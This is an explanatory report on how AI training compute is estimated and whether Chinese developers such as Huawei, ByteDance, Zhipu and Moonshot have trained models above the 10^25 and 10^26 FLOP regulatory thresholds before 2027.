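# Forecasting Chinese AI training runs above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP before 2027

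## What do 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP measure, and what is being forecast?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Both figures are common reference points, partly because lawmakers in Europe and the United States wrote them into statutes, and partly because they roughly indicate how much a developer has spent on a model. Forecasters have asked whether a Chinese developer would train a model above each threshold before 1 January 2027. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and training runs this large need many chips, so the answer is also some evidence of how much the restrictions limit Chinese developers.

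Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defends its use mainly on practical grounds, because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost. The study also acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has weakened, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability and newer models improve considerably when they use more compute while answering.

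The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds are amounts of arithmetic. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

### Estimating from the model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are short strings that are often part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer's software feeds the model a batch of tokens, compares its predictions with the text that followed, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

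One example is Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports training on about 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, which works out to roughly 230,000 rounds of adjustment.

The simplest estimate of training compute needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 combines about 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and about 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, a token passes through the model, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. For each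 layer, the software has to compute one set of corrections for the layer's own parameters and another for its inputs, which is used to calculate the corrections for earlier layers. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. Updating the parameters adds little because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

The word "active" matters a great deal for Chinese models. In a dense model every parameter works on every token. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain 384 separate blocks of parameters, the "experts", and for any one token the model uses eight of them plus one that is always on. Of its 1.04 trillion parameters only about 32 billion do any work on a given token, and only those cost arithmetic. So:

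6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under a third of the lower threshold and 3% of the higher one. Mistakenly using the total parameter count in the formula would put Kimi K2 at 9.7 × 10^25, just below the higher threshold. With the same design, Moonshot would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 and about 520 trillion to reach 10^26.

The formula omits some of the computation done in training, including attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer, and the formula has no term for length. Erben and colleagues measured the gap for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise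 using a fuller formula only if developers start training mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more. Kimi K2 saw nearly all its data in passages of about 4,000 tokens, with a final 60 billion tokens in passages of 32,000, so the correction should again be small.

Restarts matter even less. When chips fail mid-run, the developer reloads a saved copy and repeats the lost steps, which a count of tokens leaves out. Chip failures occurred about every three hours during Meta's Llama 3 run, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced the cluster's efficiency by about 1%.

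Reinforcement learning may be a much bigger omission. After pretraining, the first phase of training on ordinary text, developers now have the model attempt tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, and the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP figure includes none of that compute. Every attempt requires forward passes, because the model must write out an answer before it can learn from it, and many attempts are wasted. A developer that uses a lot of compute in this phase could end up with a total well above what its pretraining tokens imply.

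### Estimating from the chips

The other standard estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the chip speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. No training run sustains it, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts large runs at around 30% to 50%.

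GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example of how training compute can be estimated when a developer keeps its model's details secret. According to outside reports, OpenAI trained it on roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 300 trillion FLOP/s. If OpenAI achieved a third of that peak, the cluster performed 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would have needed 97 days to reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the model. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the reported cluster size is consistent with that estimate.

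The same arithmetic shows roughly how far a typical Chinese run of 2024 was from the higher threshold. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for training calculations, 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster could have done Kimi K2's pretraining in about six weeks. It would need nearly five months for 10^25 FLOP and almost four years for 10^26. Finishing a 10^26 run in 90 days would require about 26,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, or about 43,000 at 30%.

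When the inputs are good, the two methods agree. Even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the results typically differ by no more than a factor of two, Erben and colleagues report. Epoch AI prefers to count from parameters and tokens where it can, because that avoids a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, because a developer can hand over chip-hours without revealing its model's design. The hardware method also captures attention, reinforcement learning and repeated steps automatically, provided the hours cover them. Its weakness for an outsider is that a cluster does many things besides the final run. Knowing that a company owns 40,000 chips says little about how many of them worked on one model, or for how long. (Where neither method is possible, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, which is a good deal less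 reliable.)

Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. Chips multiply numbers faster at lower precision. An H100 performs close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, because its circuits can do roughly two short multiplications in the time of one long one. The estimate has to use the speed for the format the developer trained in. Moonshot, for example, stored some intermediate values of Kimi K2 in 8 bits but avoided 8-bit arithmetic for fear of harming the model, so the 16-bit speed is the right one there. Nvidia's data sheets also often list a speed that assumes half the parameters are zero, which can be double the peak speed available to ordinary training runs.

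Epoch AI and European regulators both count 8-bit operations in full. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers of general-purpose models to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore pass 10^26 FLOP with as little as half the chip-time, although the gain in model quality may be smaller than the gain in speed. The estimate from parameters and tokens is the same for either format.

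A country's or company's stock of chips is a mixture of types, so analysts usually convert it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. A chip with half the H100's 16-bit speed counts as half an H100-equivalent. Some recent estimates instead use the B300, a newer Nvidia chip worth between two and three H100s at the same precision, so the same computing power comes to a much smaller number of B300-equivalents. The conversion works only if both speeds are for the same number format. Dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed, for example, doubles the answer. The conversion also doesn't account for memory, the connections between chips or software quality, all of which affect utilisation, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of a weaker chip will probably deliver less training than 10,000 H100s.

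### Where the thresholds fall

Epoch AI maintains a list of models that it believes were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 is listed at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the lower threshold and seven times the figure for Kimi K2. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP.

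| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens; pretraining only |
| Lower threshold | 10^25 | EU AI Act |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports of chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| Higher threshold | 10^26 | California's SB 53 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, known hardware and company statements |

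The largest American training runs now exceed both thresholds. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected from existing trends that about 30 notable models worldwide would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one.

These figures are less precise than their two significant digits suggest. Epoch AI labels its database estimates by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. All the inputs to that estimate are secondhand, though the range still seems wide given how well the reported chips and dates fit together. Even a "Confident" estimate has to reach about 3 × 10^26 before its whole 90% range is above 10^26, so an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26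 would leave real doubt about whether a run had crossed that threshold.

The lower threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act. *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated to 27 July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and extra safety duties follow. Recent amendments to the Act did not change this threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission can change it and that experts and several governments have urged it to, but that it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026.

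California uses the higher threshold. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state's technology department must give the legislature its first recommendations on updating that definition by 1 January 2027, which is also the forecasters' deadline. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

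Both legal definitions count more than pretraining. California's includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission's also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes about 6. A developer that generates data with a model of the same size and discards nine tokens in ten therefore uses about 20 FLOP per active parameter for each token it keeps, more than three times the compute needed to train on that token. Moonshot used a language model to rephrase part of Kimi K2's training text, so the European count for Kimi K2 would be above 3.0 × 10^24, but probably not by much, because most of the training data came from ordinary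 sources.

The Commission does not require developers to count compute used for failed experiments, safety tests or training a separate model from which the new one learned. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Outsiders' estimates are usually much less accurate because they lack the developer's records.

### Three readings of the forecast

"China trains a model above 10^26 FLOP" can mean at least three things, and they can come out differently for the same run.

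On the broadest reading, a run counts if a Chinese developer carries it out anywhere in the world. A company headquartered in Beijing or Hangzhou could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train there without bringing any restricted chips into China. The limits are then money, access to foreign cloud services and management's willingness to commit that much to one model.

A stricter reading requires the run to take place in China. This version is more informative about export controls, because the developer then depends on chips that are made in China, imported legally or smuggled in. It is also harder to check, because a technical report may name the type of chip, as Moonshot's did, without giving the chips' location.

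Under the remaining reading, a run counts if someone has publicly reported it with a sound calculation of its compute. For a model with published parameter and token counts, the calculation is one line of multiplication. For a closed model, it must rest on a credible account of chips, time and utilisation, or on a statement from the developer. A figure based on total instead of active parameters, or on 8-bit speeds for a 16-bit run, would not be enough. A large cluster would not be enough by itself either, because it shows only what a developer could have trained.

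Epoch AI notes that its data cover only publicly known models and that a model's release can come some time after its training. It also counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Several successful releases from one Chinese company may therefore represent a single large run.

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP run in Malaysia in mid-December 2026 and publishes the details the following March. A Chinese developer has then passed the threshold before the deadline, but no such run has happened in China. On 1 January 2027, nobody outside the company can show that either statement is true. A forecasting platform's scoring would depend on the exact wording of its question, including whether it accepts evidence that appears after the deadline. The broadest reading, which counts a Chinese developer's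 run anywhere, disclosed or not, must be at least as probable as a reading that requires the run to be in China or to be publicly confirmed by the deadline. A forecaster who gives 10^26 a low probability may doubt that Chinese developers will have enough chips, that the run will take place in China, or only that it will be disclosed in time.

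## Has a Chinese developer already passed 10^25 FLOP?

A Chinese developer has almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP, perhaps as early as January 2024. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries, four of them from Chinese developers: GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu (a Beijing company now called Z.ai), Doubao-pro from ByteDance (best known for TikTok), and Pangu Ultra from Huawei. The estimates differ a lot in quality. Huawei published the numbers needed to calculate Pangu Ultra's compute, while the figure for GLM-4-Plus was inferred from its test scores.

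| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Label on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | May 2024 (see below) | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |

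These labels differ from the "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" grades in Epoch AI's main database. Judging by the models that appear in both, "High-precision" mostly corresponds to "Confident" (within a factor of three) and "Low-precision" to "Likely" (within a factor of ten). If so, the range for each of the four models extends below 10^25 FLOP, so the details of each estimate matter.

Epoch AI looked for models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from leading developers, at the top of benchmark leaderboards, and among the most-downloaded large models on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It reviewed releases exhaustively only for companies it knew had enough hardware, and ByteDance was the only Chinese company among them. For other Chinese developers, it checked two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, and examined every model that scored above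 models known to be just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B.

This method will miss a large run that produced a mediocre model, or one that a developer kept to itself. Epoch AI also believes that 22 models, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, are below 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule them out. In a separate analysis of Chinese compute trends, it acknowledges that it may cover Chinese models less well than others, though it thinks the gaps are limited for the largest models. The true number of Chinese runs above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 could therefore be higher than four, or lower if some of the four estimates are too high.

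### Pangu Ultra

Pangu Ultra is the best-documented case and also the narrowest. *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025), Huawei's technical report, describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. With all the parameters active, the first formula gives:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

That estimate is 7% above the threshold. Rounding in the inputs could lower it only to about 1.06 × 10^25. About 1.9 billion of the parameters may be used only to look up tokens in a table, which requires no multiplication, and leaving them out gives 1.05 × 10^25. Counting the other omissions would raise the estimate. For a model of this width and depth, reading passages of about 4,000 tokens, attention adds roughly 3% to 7%, depending on the counting convention. Huawei's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would add more. The Pangu Team puts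 the model's compute at about 29% of that used for Llama 3.1 405B. Since that model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, this comes to 1.1 × 10^25, the figure on Epoch AI's list.

For the hardware formula, Huawei reports 8,192 of its Ascend chips and a utilisation of just over 52%, up from 43% before its engineers optimised the software. The report cites the specifications of a Huawei server that holds Ascend 910B chips. According to Epoch AI, the 910B is about three times weaker than Nvidia's H100, which implies a peak of around 330 trillion FLOP/s:

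8,192 × 330 trillion × 0.52 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

*Pangu Ultra* doesn't give the length of the run, so this formula cannot produce a separate total. It only gives the time 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken, about 88 days at 52% utilisation or 107 days at 43%. Both are within the usual two to four months for a large run.

The two methods are consistent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A run of 80 days instead of 88 would put the total at 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and "three times weaker" is too rough to settle a difference that small. The utilisation also depends on the first formula, because engineers calculate it by dividing the arithmetic the model requires, which they get from its parameters and tokens, by what the chips could have done in the same time. The hardware check would expose an error of, say, a factor of three, but not one of 7%.

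Utilisation above 50% is high for a cluster of this size, and Huawei may have an incentive to overstate it, but the report's explanation is arithmetically consistent. Huawei trained 128 copies of the model in parallel, each spread over 64 chips, and divided each copy's layers into eight consecutive stages. Chips in later stages are idle when a batch begins, as are chips in earlier stages when it ends. A batch of 2,048 passages gives each copy 16, so the idle share is 7/(7 + 16), or 30%. Huawei cut each stage into six smaller pieces so that later chips could start sooner, which reduces the idle share to 7/(7 + 96), or 6.8%. Both percentages match those in the report. A dense model is also easier to run efficiently than a mixture-of-experts model, whose chips must keep exchanging tokens. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a utilisation of only 30% for Huawei's 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts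 model.

Some doubt remains because every input comes from Huawei. The company offered Pangu Ultra to commercial customers instead of publishing it for download, so outsiders cannot count its parameters, and they cannot count the training tokens of any model. Huawei also had a commercial reason to present Ascend as suitable for large runs. If it exaggerated by even slightly less than a tenth, the true compute could be below 10^25 FLOP, although there is no particular sign that it did.

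### Doubao-pro and GLM-4

Doubao-pro exceeds 10^25 FLOP by a wider margin. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the usual estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate would have to be 2.5 times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. Yicai Global (2024) reported that ByteDance presented a new version of Doubao through its cloud business on 15 May 2024. ByteDance has kept updating the model since, so the date of the version that Epoch AI assessed is less certain. Zhipu's company history dates GLM-4 to January 2024 and calls it the first model in China to be benchmarked against GPT-4.

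Epoch AI calculated both figures from parameters and tokens, but its list gives only the results. Dividing each figure by six gives the implied product of active parameters and training tokens. For Doubao-pro, the product is about 4.2 × 10^24, which would fit 420 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 280 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. For GLM-4, it is 2 × 10^24, which would fit 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

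These models would be very large if they were dense, so the main risk is that the estimates wrongly treat them as dense. If Doubao-pro is a mixture-of-experts model and its estimate uses the total parameter count instead of the active count, the true compute could be several times lower. If it used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the figure would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The "High-precision" label suggests that Epoch AI considered the inputs good, but others can't check them against the weights because neither company has released its model's weights.

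If the label means a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, with errors equally likely in either direction, Doubao-pro has about a 91% chance of being above 10^25 and GLM-4 about 61%. If the errors were independent, the chance that both models are below 10^25 would be roughly 3%, without counting Pangu Ultra. The errors may not be fully independent, since the same analysts made both estimates, but only a large shared error would change the answer.

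Zhipu's accounts provide a separate check on GLM-4, because the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish its finances. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted compute into dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed an H800's peak speed (989 trillion FLOP/s), utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. With the same assumptions, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost between $14 million and $67 million, or about $27 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per hour. According to GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), Zhipu spent 528.9 million yuan (around $73 million) on research and development in 2023, the year before GLM-4. The middle estimate is more than a third of that total, which includes salaries.

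That is possible for a young company that spends most of its money on one flagship model, and Zhipu may have got some of its computing cheaply. But the share is large enough to make an actual figure well above 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP unlikely and one somewhat below 10^25 quite plausible. GLM-4 is therefore a weak basis for dating the first Chinese run above the threshold to January 2024. Doubao-pro is a better basis and would put the first crossing later in 2024.

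### Inferring compute from test scores

Neither formula works for GLM-4-Plus, because Zhipu did not publish enough about it. Epoch AI instead estimated the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so a score is some evidence of training compute.

Epoch AI began by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It did this both for models whose compute it already knew and for the models it wanted to estimate. For each test, it then fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using only the models of known size. A simple curve of this kind is:

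score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, m is the point at which models score 50%, and k sets how steeply scores rise. The next step is to invert the curve, so that a score gives an estimate of compute:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each test yields its own estimate, and Epoch AI took the median, so that one odd result would not have much effect.

The inversion is most reliable in the middle of the curve. Near the top, where scores level off, a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute. On the curve above, an extra percentage point at a score of 90% shifts the estimate of log compute nearly three times as far as an extra point at 50%.

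Improvements in algorithms and data are a more serious problem. They let developers get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models overestimates the compute used to train new ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain much of their performance by working longer on each answer.

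Epoch AI measured the error with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model of known compute from the data, fitted the curves without it, and compared the estimate with the true value. It repeated this for other models, and in one run it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
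| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was below the 10^25 threshold, and it also wrongly placed the middle Llama 3 model above the threshold. It overestimated all three Chinese models in the test, DeepSeek-V2 by the most.

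Errors of this size also appear outside the test, and the method's estimates can be far too high or far too low. Epoch AI originally imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but a newer Epoch AI table lists 3.8 × 10^26, six times as much.

### Does GLM-4-Plus survive the error?

The estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP stays above 10^25 if it is too high by the average error, a factor of 2.2, which would make the true figure 1.6 × 10^25. It drops below 10^25 at the far end of the interval, where dividing by 5.0 gives 7.2 × 10^24. An overestimate as large as the one for DeepSeek-V2 would also put it below, at 7.8 × 10^24. The estimate would have to be more than 3.6 times too high for the true figure to be under 10^25, and in the test only the DeepSeek-V2 estimate was that far off.

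If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and have no bias, an average error of 2.2 implies about a 10% chance of an overestimate that large. But the estimates for the three Chinese models were too high by a factor of about 2.1 on average, and correcting for that raises the chance to around 30%. Three models are very few to estimate a bias from, but there are reasons to expect one. Epoch AI points out, in an article on how laboratories with little compute keep up, that these laboratories can copy methods the leading laboratories have already tested and train on text that stronger models have generated. Both raise test scores without much compute, so a curve fitted to other models will overestimate how much compute these laboratories used.

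The cost evidence is less favourable than the test scores. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost between $43 million and $202 million, with a central estimate of about $80 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Zhipu's total research and development costs were $122.5 million in the first half of 2024, just before it released GLM-4-Plus. Denain and Wu also found that Zhipu spent about $216 million on computing for research between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but only 12.3% of that, about $27 million, went to the final training runs of the models it released after GLM-4-Plus. An $80 million run for GLM-4-Plus would have cost about three times as much as all of those later runs together.

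A run of just over 10^25 FLOP would cost about $22 million on the same middle assumptions, which fits the accounts much better. The true figure for GLM-4-Plus is therefore probably well below 3.6 × 10^25, which is the largest estimate for a Chinese model on the list and the least supported. The chance that the true figure exceeds 10^25 is not much better than even.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the other models of 2025

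The Chinese model that attracted the most attention in this period is absent from the list. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 the following month. Epoch AI puts V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, and grades the estimate "Confident". V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, so the estimate corresponds to training on about 15 trillion tokens:

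6 × 37 billion × 15.3 trillion ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware is consistent with this. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed about seven weeks at 40% utilisation for the training run. R1 required little more compute, and Epoch AI's figure for it is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

It was easy to overestimate V3's training compute, because using its total of 671 billion parameters gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The more consequential mistake was to treat DeepSeek's compute as the most that any Chinese developer had used. Epoch AI recalls that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, and that stock markets reacted strongly. It was therefore natural to assume that the best Chinese model was also the largest Chinese training run, and that no Chinese developer had reached 10^25 FLOP.

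Pangu Ultra shows why that doesn't follow. It has a fifth of V3's total parameters, yet Huawei used three times as much compute to train it, because all 135 billion parameters process every token. V3 still scored slightly higher on MMLU in the *Pangu Ultra* report, at 87.1 against 85.4. If Epoch AI's figure is right, Doubao-pro used about seven times V3's compute, but it got far less attention abroad.

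V3 also shows why the estimate for GLM-4-Plus could be too high. If DeepSeek had kept the details of V3 secret, Epoch AI would have had to estimate its training compute from test scores. An overestimate as large as the one it made for DeepSeek-V2 would then have put V3 on the list at about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Most of the well-known Chinese models of 2025 used about as much training compute as V3. Epoch AI's table, which runs through December 2025, lists 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 4.2 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.4 × 10^24 for Zhipu's GLM-4.5. All three are mixture-of-experts models. If the earlier figures for Zhipu are right, the company used less than half as much compute for GLM-4.5 as it had for GLM-4 eighteen months before. The switch to mixture-of-experts could have reduced the compute needed, or the drop could be another sign that the older estimates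 are too high.

Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, is the only later Chinese model that the table places above 10^25 FLOP, with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI grades the estimate only "Speculative" (within a factor of 30), so the range runs from 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, from below 10^25 to above 10^26. The table gives no active parameter count, only a total of around a trillion, about the same as Kimi K2's. Qwen3-Max therefore adds little to the case that Chinese developers had passed 10^25 before 2026, when models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared.

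## How close do the largest Chinese runs of 2026 come to 10^26 FLOP?

The best-documented large Chinese run of 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which probably took around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 30% of the 10^26 threshold. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max may have used a similar amount of compute, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably used about 10^25 FLOP or less. The main candidate for reaching 10^26 is a model with up to 10 trillion parameters that ByteDance was reportedly pretraining in August, but the press reports omit most of the information needed to estimate its training compute.

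Epoch AI's table of training compute covers none of these models, so each estimate has to start from what the developers and the press have reported.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, according to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. K3 was a new pretraining run, not an extension of K2. It has a different attention design, more than twice as many experts per layer, and an image encoder that Moonshot trained from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The technical report that followed has more exact figures, which the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reproduces: 2.78 trillion parameters in total and 104.2 billion active. So:

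6 × 104.2 billion ≈ 6.25 × 10^11 FLOP per token

At that rate, Moonshot would have reached 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens and would have needed about 160 trillion for 10^26.

The active parameter count is unusually reliable, because anyone can download the weights and reproduce the count from the model's published dimensions. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card, lists 896 experts per layer, each with an input width of 3,584 and an inner width of 3,072. An expert of this type has three matrices of that size, or about 33 million parameters. Across 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, and the 16 per layer that a token uses hold 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so active parameters are in the attention layers, the two experts that are always on, and other parts that every token passes through. Multiplying the total parameter count by the share of experts in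 use (16 of 896, or 1.8%) would leave out most of these, giving about 50 billion active parameters and half the true compute.

The number of training tokens is much less certain. Moonshot's announcement doesn't give one, and NVIDIA's model card for K3 lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed". Moonshot's earlier models suggest a range of about 15 to 30 trillion. The company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and training K3 on the same number would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. Moonshot built K2.5, the January 2026 update, by training K2's base model further. According to AgentWiki, a weak source, this added 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, for a total of about 30 trillion. The same total would put K3 at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

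Moonshot may also have increased the training data in proportion to active parameters. It trained K2 on about 480 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, K3 would have used about 50 trillion tokens and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than ten times K2's compute, because active parameters and tokens would both be more than three times as large.

A count of 160 trillion tokens is hard to believe, because it would be ten times K2's and more than half of the world's public, high-quality, human-written text. Epoch AI puts that total at about 300 trillion tokens, according to *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). Moonshot could have repeated or rephrased text to get more tokens, but it would have had little reason to use that many for a model of this size.

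The reported hardware gives a separate estimate. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, and several sources told it that they were H200s, according to The Next Web. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed. Huawei achieved 30% utilisation with its large mixture-of-experts model, and with that figure:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

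At this speed, 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about two months, and a 90-day run would total 4.6 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take about 195 days, which is longer than the interval between K2.5 and K3, and Moonshot also needed time for reinforcement learning. To reach 10^26 in 90 days, Moonshot would have needed 65% utilisation, well above what is usual even for dense models.

The chips were also used for other work. Epoch AI found that Zhipu used only about an eighth of its research compute for final training runs. If Moonshot had the whole cluster for a year and used the same share of it for K3, the training run would total 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Both assumptions are uncertain, but this estimate is also well below 10^26.

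There are two main doubts about the hardware. Alibaba denied that it had supplied H200s, though it did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement. Moonshot also ran some of K3's published tests on H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China, with a peak of about 148 trillion FLOP/s. If the 20,000 chips were H20s, 90 days at 40% utilisation would have produced only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 would then have been trained on slightly fewer tokens than K2, which seems unlikely for a new flagship but can't be ruled out.

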